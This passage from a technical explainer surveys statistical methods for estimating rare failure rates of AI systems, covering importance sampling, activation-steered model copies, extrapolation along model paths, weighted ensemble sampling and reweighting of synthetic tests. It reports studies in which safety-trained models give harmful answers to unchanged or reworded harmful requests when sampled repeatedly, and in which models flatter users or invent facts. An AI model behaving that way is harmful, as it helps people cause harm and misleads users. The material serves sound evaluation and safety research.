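If the evaluator chooses uniformly at random, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The factor (N − M) makes the weights approach 1 as the test grows to include almost the whole pool, because selection then hardly matters. The estimate is the average of the weighted labels, and it is unbiased even if the predictor changes after each answer.

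*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared four weighted estimators of this kind with random sampling. Each method estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, using 1% of the questions. The weighted estimators had a smaller average error in only 13 of the 36 comparisons and tied in two. With only five runs per method, chance could explain many of the differences, but the results show no general advantage for weighting. Large weights probably have too much influence in such a small sample. Failures are also common on these benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues found that importance sampling saves little in that case.

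Huang and colleagues estimate the system's average result on a benchmark without importance weights. Their method predicts the system's result on every question from other models' results on the same questions, updates the predictions after each test, and averages them over the whole benchmark. It also chooses the questions that most reduce the uncertainty of this average. Across the nine benchmarks, the error averaged 6.7 percentage points with random sampling and 1.5 with this method. When the method used random questions, the error was 2.7 points, so most of the improvement came from the other models' results.

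That reliance on other models is also a weakness. Huang and colleagues' proof that their estimate is unbiased assumes that the tested model's results follow the same distribution as the other models' results. Using results from dissimilar models increased the error by up to 100 times. A new model with a new kind of failure could easily violate the assumption.

Active testing corrects only for the choice of questions from the pool. If the developer in the example had a pool of 100,000 generated requests, a perfectly weighted test of 1,000 of them would still give a failure rate of around 8.33%, because that is the pool's average.

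### Failures that the proposal neglects

A proposal fitted to known failures can miss unknown ones, giving an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 requests from real use to find out where the assistant fails. On average, these produce 0.9 failures on ordinary requests, 0.9 on ambiguous ones and 2 on manipulative ones. In about one in seven such samples, the assistant fails only on manipulative requests. If the developer then tests only manipulative requests, another 1,000 tests give a weighted failure rate of about 0.20%, with a standard error of 0.013 percentage points. This estimate is 14 standard errors below the true rate of 0.38%.

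Taking small steps, as Kim and colleagues do, would restore coverage but wouldn't reliably fix the estimate. After ten steps towards manipulative requests, 31% of the requests drawn from the proposal would still be ordinary and 3% would be ambiguous. The weighted failure rate would be unbiased, but more than half of 1,000-test evaluations would contain no failures on ordinary or ambiguous requests and would again give an estimate of about 0.20%.

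Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen with a simple system that fails when a standard normal random number is very high or very low. Suppose it fails above 4 or below −3, so that its failure rate is 0.138%. An evaluator who knows only about the high failures might centre the proposal on 4. With 10,000 tests, the estimate would be about 0.0032%, 44 times too low, and its apparent standard error would be about 2% of the estimate. As in Owen's example with two random numbers, coverage holds, but each draw has only about a one in 780 billion chance of falling below −3.

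In the general result, the true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer, but the error an evaluator calculates from the test results very probably stays moderate. Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method can produce such misleading estimates if its proposals are too simple or if it misses an important region.

Past failures can be a poor guide even when the goal is only to find another failure. Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting their agents from conditions that had caused failures during training. One humanoid had learned to handle all of them, but it still fell when started from other conditions.

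*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the usual remedy, a mixture in which each separate region of dangerous inputs has its own component, centred on the most likely input in that region. It notes that earlier driving studies used single-peaked proposals. The mixture requires the evaluator to know every region.

Yang and colleagues instead use a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of scenarios from the natural distribution and the rest from those their predictor rates as risky. They say this guarantees complete coverage of failures, but that holds only for an unlimited number of tests. A limited number can still miss a rare failure in scenarios the predictor rates as safe.

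### Certified upper bounds

Arief and colleagues respond to this danger by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. Their method relies on a condition called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input causes a failure, any input that is at least as extreme in every respect also causes one. For example, if a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes with a certain force on a slippery road, it must also crash when the braking is harder or the road more slippery. Every test without a failure then proves that all milder inputs are safe as well. The method has four steps:

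1. Run the system on a sample of inputs, which can come from the cross-entropy method, and train a neural network to recognise failures.
2. Lower the network's threshold for predicting failure until every input that it still labels safe is milder, in all respects, than some input that the system handled safely. The inputs that it labels as failures now include all true failures and perhaps some safe inputs.
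3. Search this predicted failure region for its most likely input, then for the most likely input in any part that the earlier ones don't represent, until they represent the whole region. Build a mixture with one component centred on each.
4. Draw from the mixture and use importance weights to estimate the probability of the predicted failure region, which can't be lower than the failure rate.

With enough draws, the estimate is very unlikely to fall below the true failure rate by more than a small, chosen percentage. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

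The condition is plausible for braking force but not for the failures Kim and colleagues found. A model that fails on 2/7 usually succeeds on 1/7 and 3/7. The system that fails above 4 or below −3 also violates the condition, since it fails at −5 but not at 0. Requests in ordinary language have no obvious order from mild to extreme.

For such inputs, an evaluator can still get a valid bound by using a defensive mixture and the inequality that Dietrich and colleagues use, because the bounded weights limit how much any neglected failure could add. But if a tenth of the cases come from P and no test fails, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 8.6 million tests, compared with 300,000 when sampling directly from P.

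## Altered models for estimating rare outputs

An evaluator can also hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the system's sampled replies fail. P is then the system's distribution of replies to that prompt, and Q is the distribution of replies from an altered copy that fails more often. The evaluator samples replies from the copy and weights each one by the ratio P/Q, computed from its token probabilities under the two models.

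### Harmful answers that appear only on repetition

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models with safety training 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a test of whether models help with such requests. They added no jailbreaks. For each request, they recorded the greedy answer, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

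| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts toward the right-hand column if just one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so the column doesn't show failure rates. Judge errors can also inflate it. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model would appear to have a harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests, so its false alarm rate on that model's answers can't be much higher than two in 100,000, though it could be higher on the other models' answers.

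Producing this table took more than 15 million answers, and 10,000 samples per request still give little information about failures rarer than one in a few thousand.

### Reweighting an altered copy

Angell and colleagues alter a model while it writes by shifting its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. This requires no training, and they can choose the strength of the shift. A stronger shift produces more failures but makes the altered model's replies less like the original's, which increases the variance of the importance weights.

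Two methods keep sampling close to the original model. The first mixes the altered and original models at every token, so that each token's probability is a weighted average of its probabilities under the two models. The second switches back to the original model after the first few tokens. The remaining tokens are then sampled with their original probabilities, so they don't affect the weight.

Mixing alone still allows very large weights for long replies. In an equal mixture of the two models, a token can be at most twice as likely under the original as under the mixture, but over 100 tokens the weight could still reach 2^100. If the altered copy also switches back to the original model after five tokens, no weight can exceed 2^5, or 32.

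Suppose a model complies with a request once in 10,000 replies. Compliance always begins in the first few tokens and always leads to a failure. An altered copy begins to comply 20% of the time, and the original model then generates the rest of the reply. If the copy's way of complying matches the original's, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and 500 replies give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million replies for the same precision. If the altered copy instead generated another 200 tokens and diverged from the original by 0.01 nats at each of them, the relative error would rise to about 74% (assuming roughly normal log weights). Switching back to the original therefore helps most when the first few tokens determine whether the reply will be a failure.

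Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the shift, the mixing share and the switching point. They take a tenth of the requests, generate replies with randomly chosen settings, and weight the failures to represent the original model. They then pick the settings that give these weighted failures the highest average log probability. They can compare further settings without generating new replies, because the models only have to score the existing ones. They then use the same chosen settings for all requests.

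For most requests, the estimates from 1,000 weighted replies were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts in reply to innocent but leading questions, and the method saved more samples on the rarer behavior. Overall, they report that their estimates agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, not counting those used to choose the settings.

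The evidence for this agreement is much stronger for common failures than for rare ones. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 direct samples, and 37% of the time it doesn't appear at all. The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, so at such low rates it includes mainly requests where direct sampling happened to give a high estimate. Some estimates are far too small to check by direct sampling, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4. The model may almost never fail on that request, or the estimate may be too low because the altered copy produced failures that the original would hardly ever write and none of the original's typical failures.

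### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

Another approach is to measure the failure rate in models that fail often and extrapolate to the model of interest. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts with versions of a model from before and after training that makes a failure rarer. In its main example, Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. A plain equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information, whereas a safe comparison takes the same time whatever the tokens are. Two thousand replies from each version usually contain no failure, so direct sampling on that scale can't show whether the training helped.

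Combining the two versions' token probabilities in different proportions gives a path of models. The number α is a model's position on this path, with the later version at −1 and the earlier one at 0. Values above 0 continue in the same direction, so failures become more common.

An existing method, logit-path extrapolation, labels replies at several points on a path of this kind. It plots the logarithm of the failure rate against α, fits a straight line, and extends the line to the model of interest. ALE needs labels at only one point because it calculates the slope of the line from the failures found there. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing replies,

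P(α) = Σ p_α(x), over all failing replies x,

so its logarithm changes at the rate

d log P(α)/dα = Σ [p_α(x)/P(α)] · d log p_α(x)/dα, over the same replies.

The term in square brackets is the probability of reply x given that the reply is a failure. The slope is therefore the average, over failures, of how quickly each failure's log probability changes with α. The evaluator can compute this for every sampled failure from the token probabilities of the two versions. If the average is s at the measured point α*, the estimated failure rate at another point β is

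P(β) ≈ P(α*) · exp[−s(α* − β)].

In the main example, Reichherzer and colleagues found 124 failures in 1,024 replies (12.1%) at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, the estimated failure rate for the later version, 5.5 units away, would be about 3 in 100,000. An error of only 0.2 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of three.

The line has to bend because no failure rate can exceed 100%. ALE uses unlabelled replies to choose a point below the bend. At many values of α, it measures how far the replies diverge from those of the earlier version, and this divergence levels off as the failure rate approaches its maximum. The extrapolation depends heavily on this choice. In one test, Reichherzer and colleagues took the measurement one unit higher than the chosen point, and only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

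The batch of replies at α* also gives a reweighted estimate without further sampling, because the evaluator can compute each failure's probability under the model of interest.

### Failures of one form and of several

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct sampling on 41 failure rates, 29 for short expressions, such as the token comparison, and 12 for whole functions. Each rate was based on at least five directly observed failures. The slope-based estimate was within a factor of three of the direct one for 37 of the rates. A third estimate used the cross-entropy method to choose where on the path to draw the replies, then reweighted them. The table gives the factor by which a typical estimate differed from the direct one and, in brackets, the factor by which the estimates varied.

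| Estimate | Short expressions | Whole functions |
|---|---|---|
| Slope-based (ALE) | 1.36 (1.78) | 1.39 (2.36) |
| Reweighted, same replies | 1.35 (1.55) | 1.30 (6.25) |
| Reweighted, point chosen by cross-entropy | 1.19 (1.32) | 1.42 (4.10) |

Reweighting produced much larger errors on whole functions, which can fail in several ways, than on short expressions, where each failure takes a single form. For one function, none of the later version's failing programs appeared among the failures at α*, and the reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, while the slope-based estimate was 1.3 times too high. The slope-based estimate was closest for all five rates where the replies at α* covered less than 90% of the failures in the direct sample. For the other seven rates, a reweighted estimate was closest, and in one case the slope-based estimate was five times too high.

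The evidence that extrapolation copes better with several forms of failure is therefore limited to five rates. Two of these are for a function that converts a user-supplied file, and they are affected by a flaw in the benchmark's security test. Every program in the direct sample that the test counted as a failure had loaded the file safely but didn't catch one type of error, which doesn't demonstrate the security flaw in question.

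There is also no general reason to expect extrapolation to succeed when the sampled replies are missing a form of failure. Suppose a model fails in one way once in a million replies and in another way once in 100,000. On the path, the rate of the first failure rises to 12% and the rate of the second does not change. A batch of 1,024 replies would contain about 120 of the first failure and almost certainly none of the second. Even if the first failure followed a straight line, both methods would estimate a rate of about one in a million, which is 11 times too low. Because the two estimates would agree, comparing them would not reveal the error.

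Even when a sample contains many failures, missing one can also make a reweighted estimate far too low. In a separate test, Reichherzer and colleagues drew replies from further along the path. At three units beyond the usual point, the typical reweighted estimate was still within a factor of 1.33, but one was 283 times too low. The batch for that estimate lacked a text that had supplied 99.1% of the corresponding estimate at two units.

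ALE reduces labelling more than computation. For the short expressions, it used about 14,300 labelled replies, a quarter of what the cross-entropy version needed. It also drew about 36,000 unlabelled replies, so the two methods generated similar numbers in total. The saving matters if labelling requires a person or an expensive model, but not for short expressions, which a simple program can check. All the results come from tests of one model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code.

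### Moving effort to promising partial replies

An evaluator can also leave the model unaltered and generate more continuations of the partial replies that seem likely to end in failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a method from molecular simulation for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Start N replies to the same prompt, each with weight 1/N, and let the original model write the first few tokens of each.
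2. Sort the partial replies into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure.
3. Decide how many partial replies each group should have from now on. Fill these places by drawing from the group's current members with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
4. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
5. Let the original model continue every reply, and repeat steps 2 to 4 at regular intervals.
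6. When all replies are complete, add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial replies look as if the model is about to comply with a harmful request, and the other 990 look like refusals. The evaluator resamples each group to 500 replies, so each copy in the smaller group has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If 10% of the compliant-looking replies and none of the refusals end in failure, the test produces about 50 failures with a total weight of 0.001. This matches the true failure rate of one in 1,000. Direct sampling of 1,000 replies would have produced only one failure on average.

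The grouping can't bias the estimate. A partial reply with weight w_i, in a group with total weight W and n new places, fills each place with probability w_i/W, and each place has weight W/n. The expected weight of its copies is therefore

n × (w_i/W) × (W/n) = w_i.

The expected total weight of the failures equals the true failure rate, because copying and removing partial replies doesn't change the expected weight of each one and the original model writes every continuation. Liu and colleagues prove this for any number of replies and any grouping that uses only what has happened so far.

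Copying adds no information about how often replies become promising. In the example, the estimate depends on the 10 compliant-looking replies among the first 1,000, and that count has a relative standard error of about 32%. The later continuations raise the estimate's relative standard error to about 34%, compared with about 100% for direct sampling. Regrouping at several points can help with failures that develop in stages, but not with failures that appear without warning in the last few tokens.

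Liu and colleagues group early partial replies by the model's internal activations and later ones by the judge's score for the text so far. On one story prompt with a true rate of 1.24 in 100,000, their best version had about half the variance of direct sampling with the same 14,336 samples. By the same calculation, the method of Angell and colleagues had 1.6 times the variance of direct sampling. Liu and colleagues instead emphasise that the average over 40 runs differed from the reference rate by 4.2% with Weighted Ensemble and by 34.7% with the altered model. Both averages are within one standard error of the reference, so chance could explain that difference.

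The method seems to improve little on direct sampling when failures aren't rare. For one type of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with a failure rate of 2.59%, estimates from 1,024 samples varied by 0.52 percentage points between runs, compared with a standard error of 0.50 for direct sampling. For another type, with a rate of 0.25%, the estimates varied by 0.07 points, compared with 0.16 for direct sampling, although five runs are too few to measure the variation well.

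An unaltered model has another advantage if the evaluator later changes the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counts as toxic and reused the replies they already had. After the largest change, the altered model's estimate was 58% too low, because its settings favored the original failures. The best Weighted Ensemble versions were within about 2%.

Dorman and colleagues also generate text with the original model. Their Markov chain cuts a text at some point, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the result. They run the chain with several strengths of skew and combine all the texts into one weighted estimate.

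The three main approaches rely on different conditions:

| Method | What has to be true | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting an altered copy | The sample contains every form of failure that contributes much to the rate | Token probabilities of both models |
| Extrapolating with ALE | The log failure rate follows a straight line down to the model of interest | Token probabilities of both versions |
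| Weighted Ensemble | Promising partial replies are recognisable early enough | The ability to continue partial replies |

Weighted Ensemble could therefore work with a model whose probabilities are hidden, if the judge's score alone guides the grouping. This version is less reliable, and on the story prompt it had more than twice the variance of direct sampling.

### From one prompt to deployment

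The failure rate in deployment depends on how often users send each prompt, so even exact failure rates for every tested prompt aren't enough to calculate it. A developer who knew the assistant's exact failure rate for each of the three types of request, but not how common each type is in real use, could conclude only that the overall rate is between 0.1% and 20%.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the type of request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst version. If one user in 1,000 used the worst version and everyone else used the original, the average failure rate would be more than 2,000 times the original wording's rate.

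Direct sampling confirmed that such differences are common. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the 100 original requests and to 61% of the worst versions. Some new versions also changed the content slightly. For instance, one request for help with a dishonest refund claim no longer mentioned tricking the shop.

Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a failure rate above τ is

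1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of prompts exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. Angell and colleagues split the 7,725 rewritten requests at random, estimated F from 30% of them, and predicted the worst case among the rest. The predictions were accurate at several thresholds.

This test shows that the formula works when the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. Both parts contained Grok-3's versions of the same 309 requests, so the test doesn't measure how real users phrase their requests or how often they make them. The observed shares also can't predict a failure rate higher than any in the first part, however large n is. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, provides curves for extending the tail, but Angell and colleagues didn't rely on them.

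They suggest building a model of ordinary user prompts and estimating failure rates over its output. For multi-turn conversations, they propose a simulated user that responds to the altered model. The probabilities of the user's turns are the same in P and Q and cancel, so the weight depends only on the probabilities of the tested model's tokens. The weights therefore correct for changes to the tested model but not for differences between simulated and real users.

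## Reweighting when the real input distribution is unknown

An evaluator can estimate the importance weight P(x)/Q(x) without knowing either probability. This matters because nobody can calculate P(x) for the messages of real users. The estimate requires either a sample of real requests or aggregate statistics, such as the share of each type of request in real use. The sampled requests don't need labels, which saves work when labeling requires people to judge responses. Aggregate statistics are even easier to obtain, since a company can publish them without revealing any conversations.

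### Weights from a classifier

The evaluator mixes m real requests with n generated ones and trains a classifier to predict which are real. Let c(x) be the predicted probability that request x is real. If the classifier is accurate, Bayes' rule gives

c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = m P(x) / (n Q(x)),

so the estimated weight is

w_est(x) = (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

With 1,000 requests from each source, the mixture in the example contains 900 real and 300 generated ordinary requests. The classifier should give each of these a 75% chance of being real, and the odds of 75 to 25 give the correct weight of 3. The mixture also contains 10 real and 400 generated manipulative requests, so for these the probability is 2.4% and the weight is 0.025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, lists this method alongside others that choose the weights directly, for example by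 matching the average features of the weighted generated set to those of the real sample.

The formula works only if c(x) is a true probability, and many classifiers are overconfident. Small errors matter most near 1, where raising c(x) from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the weight. The evaluator should therefore *calibrate* the classifier on requests that it wasn't trained on. One way is to group these requests by predicted probability and replace each group's prediction with the fraction of its requests that are real.

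A second held-out set can then test the weights. Their average over generated requests should be 1, and for any feature h(x), such as length or whether the message contains code, the average of w_est(x)h(x) over generated requests should match the average of h(x) over real ones. Features related to failure are the most useful to check. Weights that average 1 can still be wrong. If the classifier uses only message length, and length is unrelated to type or source, it gives every request a probability of 50%, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 8.33%.

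### When the classifier is too accurate

In most uses of machine learning, a classifier that is right 99% of the time is a success. Here it means that the weights are nearly useless, because the generated requests hardly resemble real ones. With equal numbers of each, the accuracy of the best possible classifier determines how much the two distributions overlap:

Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

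When the overlap is at most one half, the effective sample size can't exceed the overlap times n. In the example, the best classifier labels ordinary requests as real and all others as generated, and is right 80% of the time. The overlap is 40%, so the limit for 1,000 tests is 400, just above the actual effective sample size of 367. At 99% accuracy the overlap is 2%, and 1,000 generated requests have an effective sample size of at most 20. Most of the weight then goes to the few generated requests that the classifier labels as real.

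Machine-like style makes this outcome likely, even when the generated requests cover the right topics at the right difficulty. Testing the wrong tasks can also cause it. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a hypothetical example of a coding benchmark that mostly tests completing single Python functions, while users need debugging and code review across several files and languages. The chapter recommends estimating weights with a classifier, but a classifier could easily distinguish these two kinds of task, so a few unusual benchmark items would probably determine the result.

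The evaluator can increase the overlap by ignoring differences that don't affect failure. Suppose the chance of failure depends only on some features h of the request, such as its topic and the skill of the manipulation. The evaluator can then replace w(x) with P(h)/Q(h), the average of w(x) over generated requests with those features. This leaves the expected failure rate unchanged and removes variation in the weights due to style.

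Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduce each text to a short list of numbers before estimating weights. They also avoid dividing by 1 − c(x), which can be close to zero. In its simplest form, their approach looks for the function a(x) that minimises

E_Q[a(x)²] − 2 E_P[a(x)].

The minimum is at a(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and the evaluator can estimate both averages from samples.

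### Weights for types of request

The simplest features are a few types of request whose shares in real use are known. In *post-stratification*, the evaluator measures the failure rate on generated requests of each type and averages these rates using the real shares:

estimate = Σ P_k × (failures of type k)/(tests of type k).

This gives each test of type k the weight P_k/Q_k from before, with the type's actual share of the test in place of Q_k.

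Sometimes the evaluator knows the totals for two attributes separately, such as type and language, but not how often each combination occurs. *Raking* adjusts the weights until they match both sets of totals:

1. Multiply the weights within each type by a constant so that the types have their real shares.
2. Do the same for each language, which slightly disturbs the shares of the types.
3. Repeat both steps until the weights stop changing.

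Raking takes the relationship between the attributes from the generated set. If type and language are unrelated there, they stay unrelated after raking. The estimate will then be too low if real users send manipulative requests mostly in languages that the assistant handles badly.

Evaluators also need a reliable way to assign types. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of ordinary requests as manipulative. The apparent share of manipulative requests in real use then rises from 1% to 1.9%, and almost half of the requests with that label are harmless, compared with fewer than 1% in the generated set. Post-stratification would apply a failure rate of almost 20% to the whole 1.9% and estimate the overall failure rate at 0.56%, nearly 50% higher than the true rate.

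### Residual bias within types

Post-stratification assumes that the system fails equally often on real and generated requests of the same type. Guerdan and colleagues call a more general version of this assumption "no concept drift" and point out that it requires a sufficiently rich description of each case. If the description is the full text, the assumption holds because the same message has the same chance of failure whether it is real or generated. However, weights for full texts are usually impossible to estimate well. Grouping requests into types makes the weights easy to estimate, but it also makes the assumption much harder to satisfy.

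Take again the generator whose manipulative requests succeed 5% of the time instead of 20%. The reweighted failure rate is

90% × 0.1% + 9% × 1% + 1% × 5% = 0.23%,

instead of 0.38%. This is still much better than the raw rate of 2.33%. But the average weight is exactly 1, and nothing else in the weights reveals the error. With 100,000 tests, the 95% interval would run from about 0.20% to 0.26% and exclude the true rate.

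Such errors can be large when a model simulates survey respondents. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) gave GPT-4o the demographic and political profiles of real people in a Pew Research Center panel and had it answer for each person whether they approved of the US president. They then applied Pew's survey weights, so the mix of personas matched the population as well as the mix of real respondents did. They estimated approval for 12 survey dates in four regions, separately among supporters of the president's party and of the opposing party. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real missed the true values in all 48 cases.

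GPT-4o exaggerated party loyalty. For the two most recent surveys, it put approval at around 95% among the president's own party and near zero among the other party. Across all the surveys, the real figures were roughly 60–85% and 3–17%. Reweighting corrects the mix of personas but doesn't change their answers. Likewise, a developer testing an agent on simulated customers could give each dialect its real share of the conversations, but the agent's success with simulated speakers of a dialect could still differ from its success with real ones.

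The size of the remaining error follows from the definition of the weights. If the evaluator estimates the weights from separate data, the reweighted rate has an expected value of E_Q[w_est f]. With full coverage, the true rate is E_Q[w f], so the *residual bias* is

E_Q[w_est f] − E_Q[w f] = E_Q[(w_est − w) f].

An error in the weights matters only where the system can fail. For the manipulative requests, suppose that skilful attempts succeed 38% of the time and crude ones 2% of the time. Half of the real attempts are skilful, which gives 20%, but only one in twelve generated attempts is, which gives 5%. The correct weights are 0.15 for skilful attempts and about 0.014 for crude ones, while post-stratification gives both 0.025. The contributions to the bias are:

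| Type of attempt | Share from the generator | w_est − w | Failure rate | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilful | 3.3% | −0.125 | 38% | −0.158 |
| Crude | 36.7% | +0.011 | 2% | +0.008 |
| Total | | | | −0.150 |

Treating skilful and crude attempts as separate types would remove the bias. With 1,000 tests, it would raise the standard error only slightly, from 0.173 to 0.177 points. Other divisions raise it more. Suppose the developer also separates short and long ordinary requests. The generator writes equally many of each, but 82.5% of all real requests are short ordinary ones and 7.5% are long ordinary ones. Their weights become 5.5 and 0.5 instead of 3, and the standard error rises to 0.22 points. This extra split removes no bias if the assistant fails equally often on short and long ordinary requests.

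The shares of finer types are also harder to estimate. A sample of 1,000 real requests would contain about five skilful attempts at manipulation on average, but could easily contain two or eight. If the developer keeps splitting the types, each one eventually contains a single text, and the problem of the overly accurate classifier returns.

In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead try to bound the remaining error. They divide the possible inputs into regions and compare the system's loss (its error score) on generated and real inputs within each region. If the generator produces the right share of inputs from each region, the average absolute difference in loss is an upper limit on the bias. They used simulated and tabular data to test a method based on related bounds.

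For rare, partly random failures, the limit on the bias is too loose to be useful. If two requests each have a 20% chance of failure, exactly one fails 32% of the time, so their losses often differ even though their risks are identical. With a perfect generator and the three types of request, the limit would be 0.68 points, which is more than the failure rate.

With a residual bias of 0.15 points, even an unlimited generated test is no more accurate than running the assistant on about 1,700 real requests and counting the failures. A developer who can do that has little reason to reweight.

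### Combining weights with a failure predictor

If real data are scarcer or hard to label, an evaluator can still use them to correct a generated test. The main methods need different data from real use:

| Method | What must be real | What may be synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust estimation | A sample of inputs, without labels | The labelled test inputs |
| Prediction-powered inference | All inputs, with trusted labels for some | Labels for the other inputs |
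| GESPI | A small labelled test | A further labelled test of any quality |
| Task exchangeability | Labelled tests from comparable earlier tasks | The entire test for the current task |

The *doubly robust* estimator adds a failure predictor g(x), which estimates the chance that the system fails on x. The evaluator averages the predictions over m real requests and adds the predictor's weighted errors on n generated tests:

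(1/m) Σ g(real request) + (1/n) Σ w_est(x_i) [y_i − g(x_i)].

The expected value is E_P[g] + E_Q[w_est (f − g)], and the true failure rate equals E_P[g] + E_Q[w (f − g)]. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

E_Q[(w_est − w)(f − g)].

This is the same residual bias as before, with f replaced by the predictor's error. It is zero if either the weights or the predictions are correct, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, the bias comes from the product of their errors.

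In the example, suppose the weights ignore the difference between skilful and crude attempts, and the predictor gives skilful ones a 30% chance of success instead of 38% but is otherwise correct. The weights alone give an estimate of 0.23%, and the predictor alone gives 0.34%. The doubly robust estimate is about 0.35%, which removes four fifths of the residual bias. The standard error stays at about 0.17 points or slightly higher, because the assistant's answers are random and even a perfect predictor can't predict which will fail.

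The predictor often depends on the same information as the weights. If it can't distinguish skilful from crude attempts either, it learns a 5% success rate for manipulation from the generated tests. Its average prediction over real requests is then 0.23%, and its errors on generated requests average zero, so the final estimate is still 0.23%.

An evaluator must also test the predictor on data it was not trained on. A predictor that had memorised the test labels would make no errors on them, leaving nothing to correct. Guerdan and colleagues solve this with cross-fitting. They divide the data into several parts, calculate the errors on each part with a predictor and weights trained on the others, and average the results.

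Their application concerns human ratings of AI outputs. The raters in a study may be younger or better educated than the people who will use the system, and they may skip disturbing content. The weights correct for both. For instance, if raters skip half of the responses of some kind, each rating they give for that kind counts twice. A language model also rates every output while playing a person with given characteristics, and the predictor uses these persona ratings as an input. The personas therefore simulate raters, not users who write requests.

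Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on one fully simulated dataset and two real rating datasets, PRISM and DICES, varying the sampling bias and the quality of the personas. Its confidence intervals remained valid under more sampling bias than those of the competing methods. Because they introduced the bias themselves, the tests don't show whether evaluators can identify the relevant characteristics in an ordinary study.

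### Correcting cheap labels with a few trusted ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is the special case in which all the inputs come from P, so no weights are necessary. The evaluator has trusted labels y for n inputs and cheap labels ŷ, usually from a model, for these and N others. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ ŷ_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − ŷ_i).

The second average corrects the bias in the cheap labels but not the bias in the generator. If both sets of inputs came from the generator in the example, the method would accurately estimate 8.33%. Guerdan and colleagues found that two refined versions of the method gave badly misleading intervals when the labelled inputs came from a different distribution than the others.

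When failures are rare, the automatic labels also have to be very accurate. Suppose people label the responses to 1,000 real requests, and an automatic judge labels these and 100,000 more. The judge catches every failure but also flags one in 200 harmless responses. The standard error is 0.195 percentage points using the human labels alone, but 0.22 for the prediction-powered estimate, because the judge's false alarms are more common than the failures and their rate has to be estimated from the 1,000 human-labelled responses.

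The evaluator can avoid this by multiplying the cheap labels by a constant in both averages. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best constant and the resulting variance for a similar problem, in which the cheap result comes from a simulation of a real test drive. With n real results, k further simulations and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the variance is

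(1/n) × [1 − ρ² k/(k + n)] × Var(y).

In the example, ρ² between the human and automatic labels is 0.43. With the best constant, also about 0.43, the standard error falls to 0.147 points, which is as precise as using about 1,740 human labels.

The formula also shows when the real sample alone would be almost as good. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance by at most 9%, while a correlation of 0.9 can make each real result as informative as up to five real results used alone. Luo and colleagues reduced the uncertainty in tests with self-driving cars and a four-legged robot, where a simulation can predict much of what happens in a given run.

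This method works less well when the assistant fails at random. Suppose a developer pairs each real request with a perfect imitation and runs the assistant once on each. Under the example's assumptions, the correlation between the two labels is only 0.10, so even unlimited further imitations would reduce the variance by only about 1%. An automatic judge can help much more because it evaluates the same response as the human judge.

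### Guarantees for imperfect synthetic data

The methods so far depend on assumptions about the generated data or the cheap labels. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, propose a method, GESPI, whose guarantee holds for synthetic data of any quality. To test whether one model beats another, the evaluator runs the same statistical test three times:

1. On the real data, with a 5% chance of a false positive.
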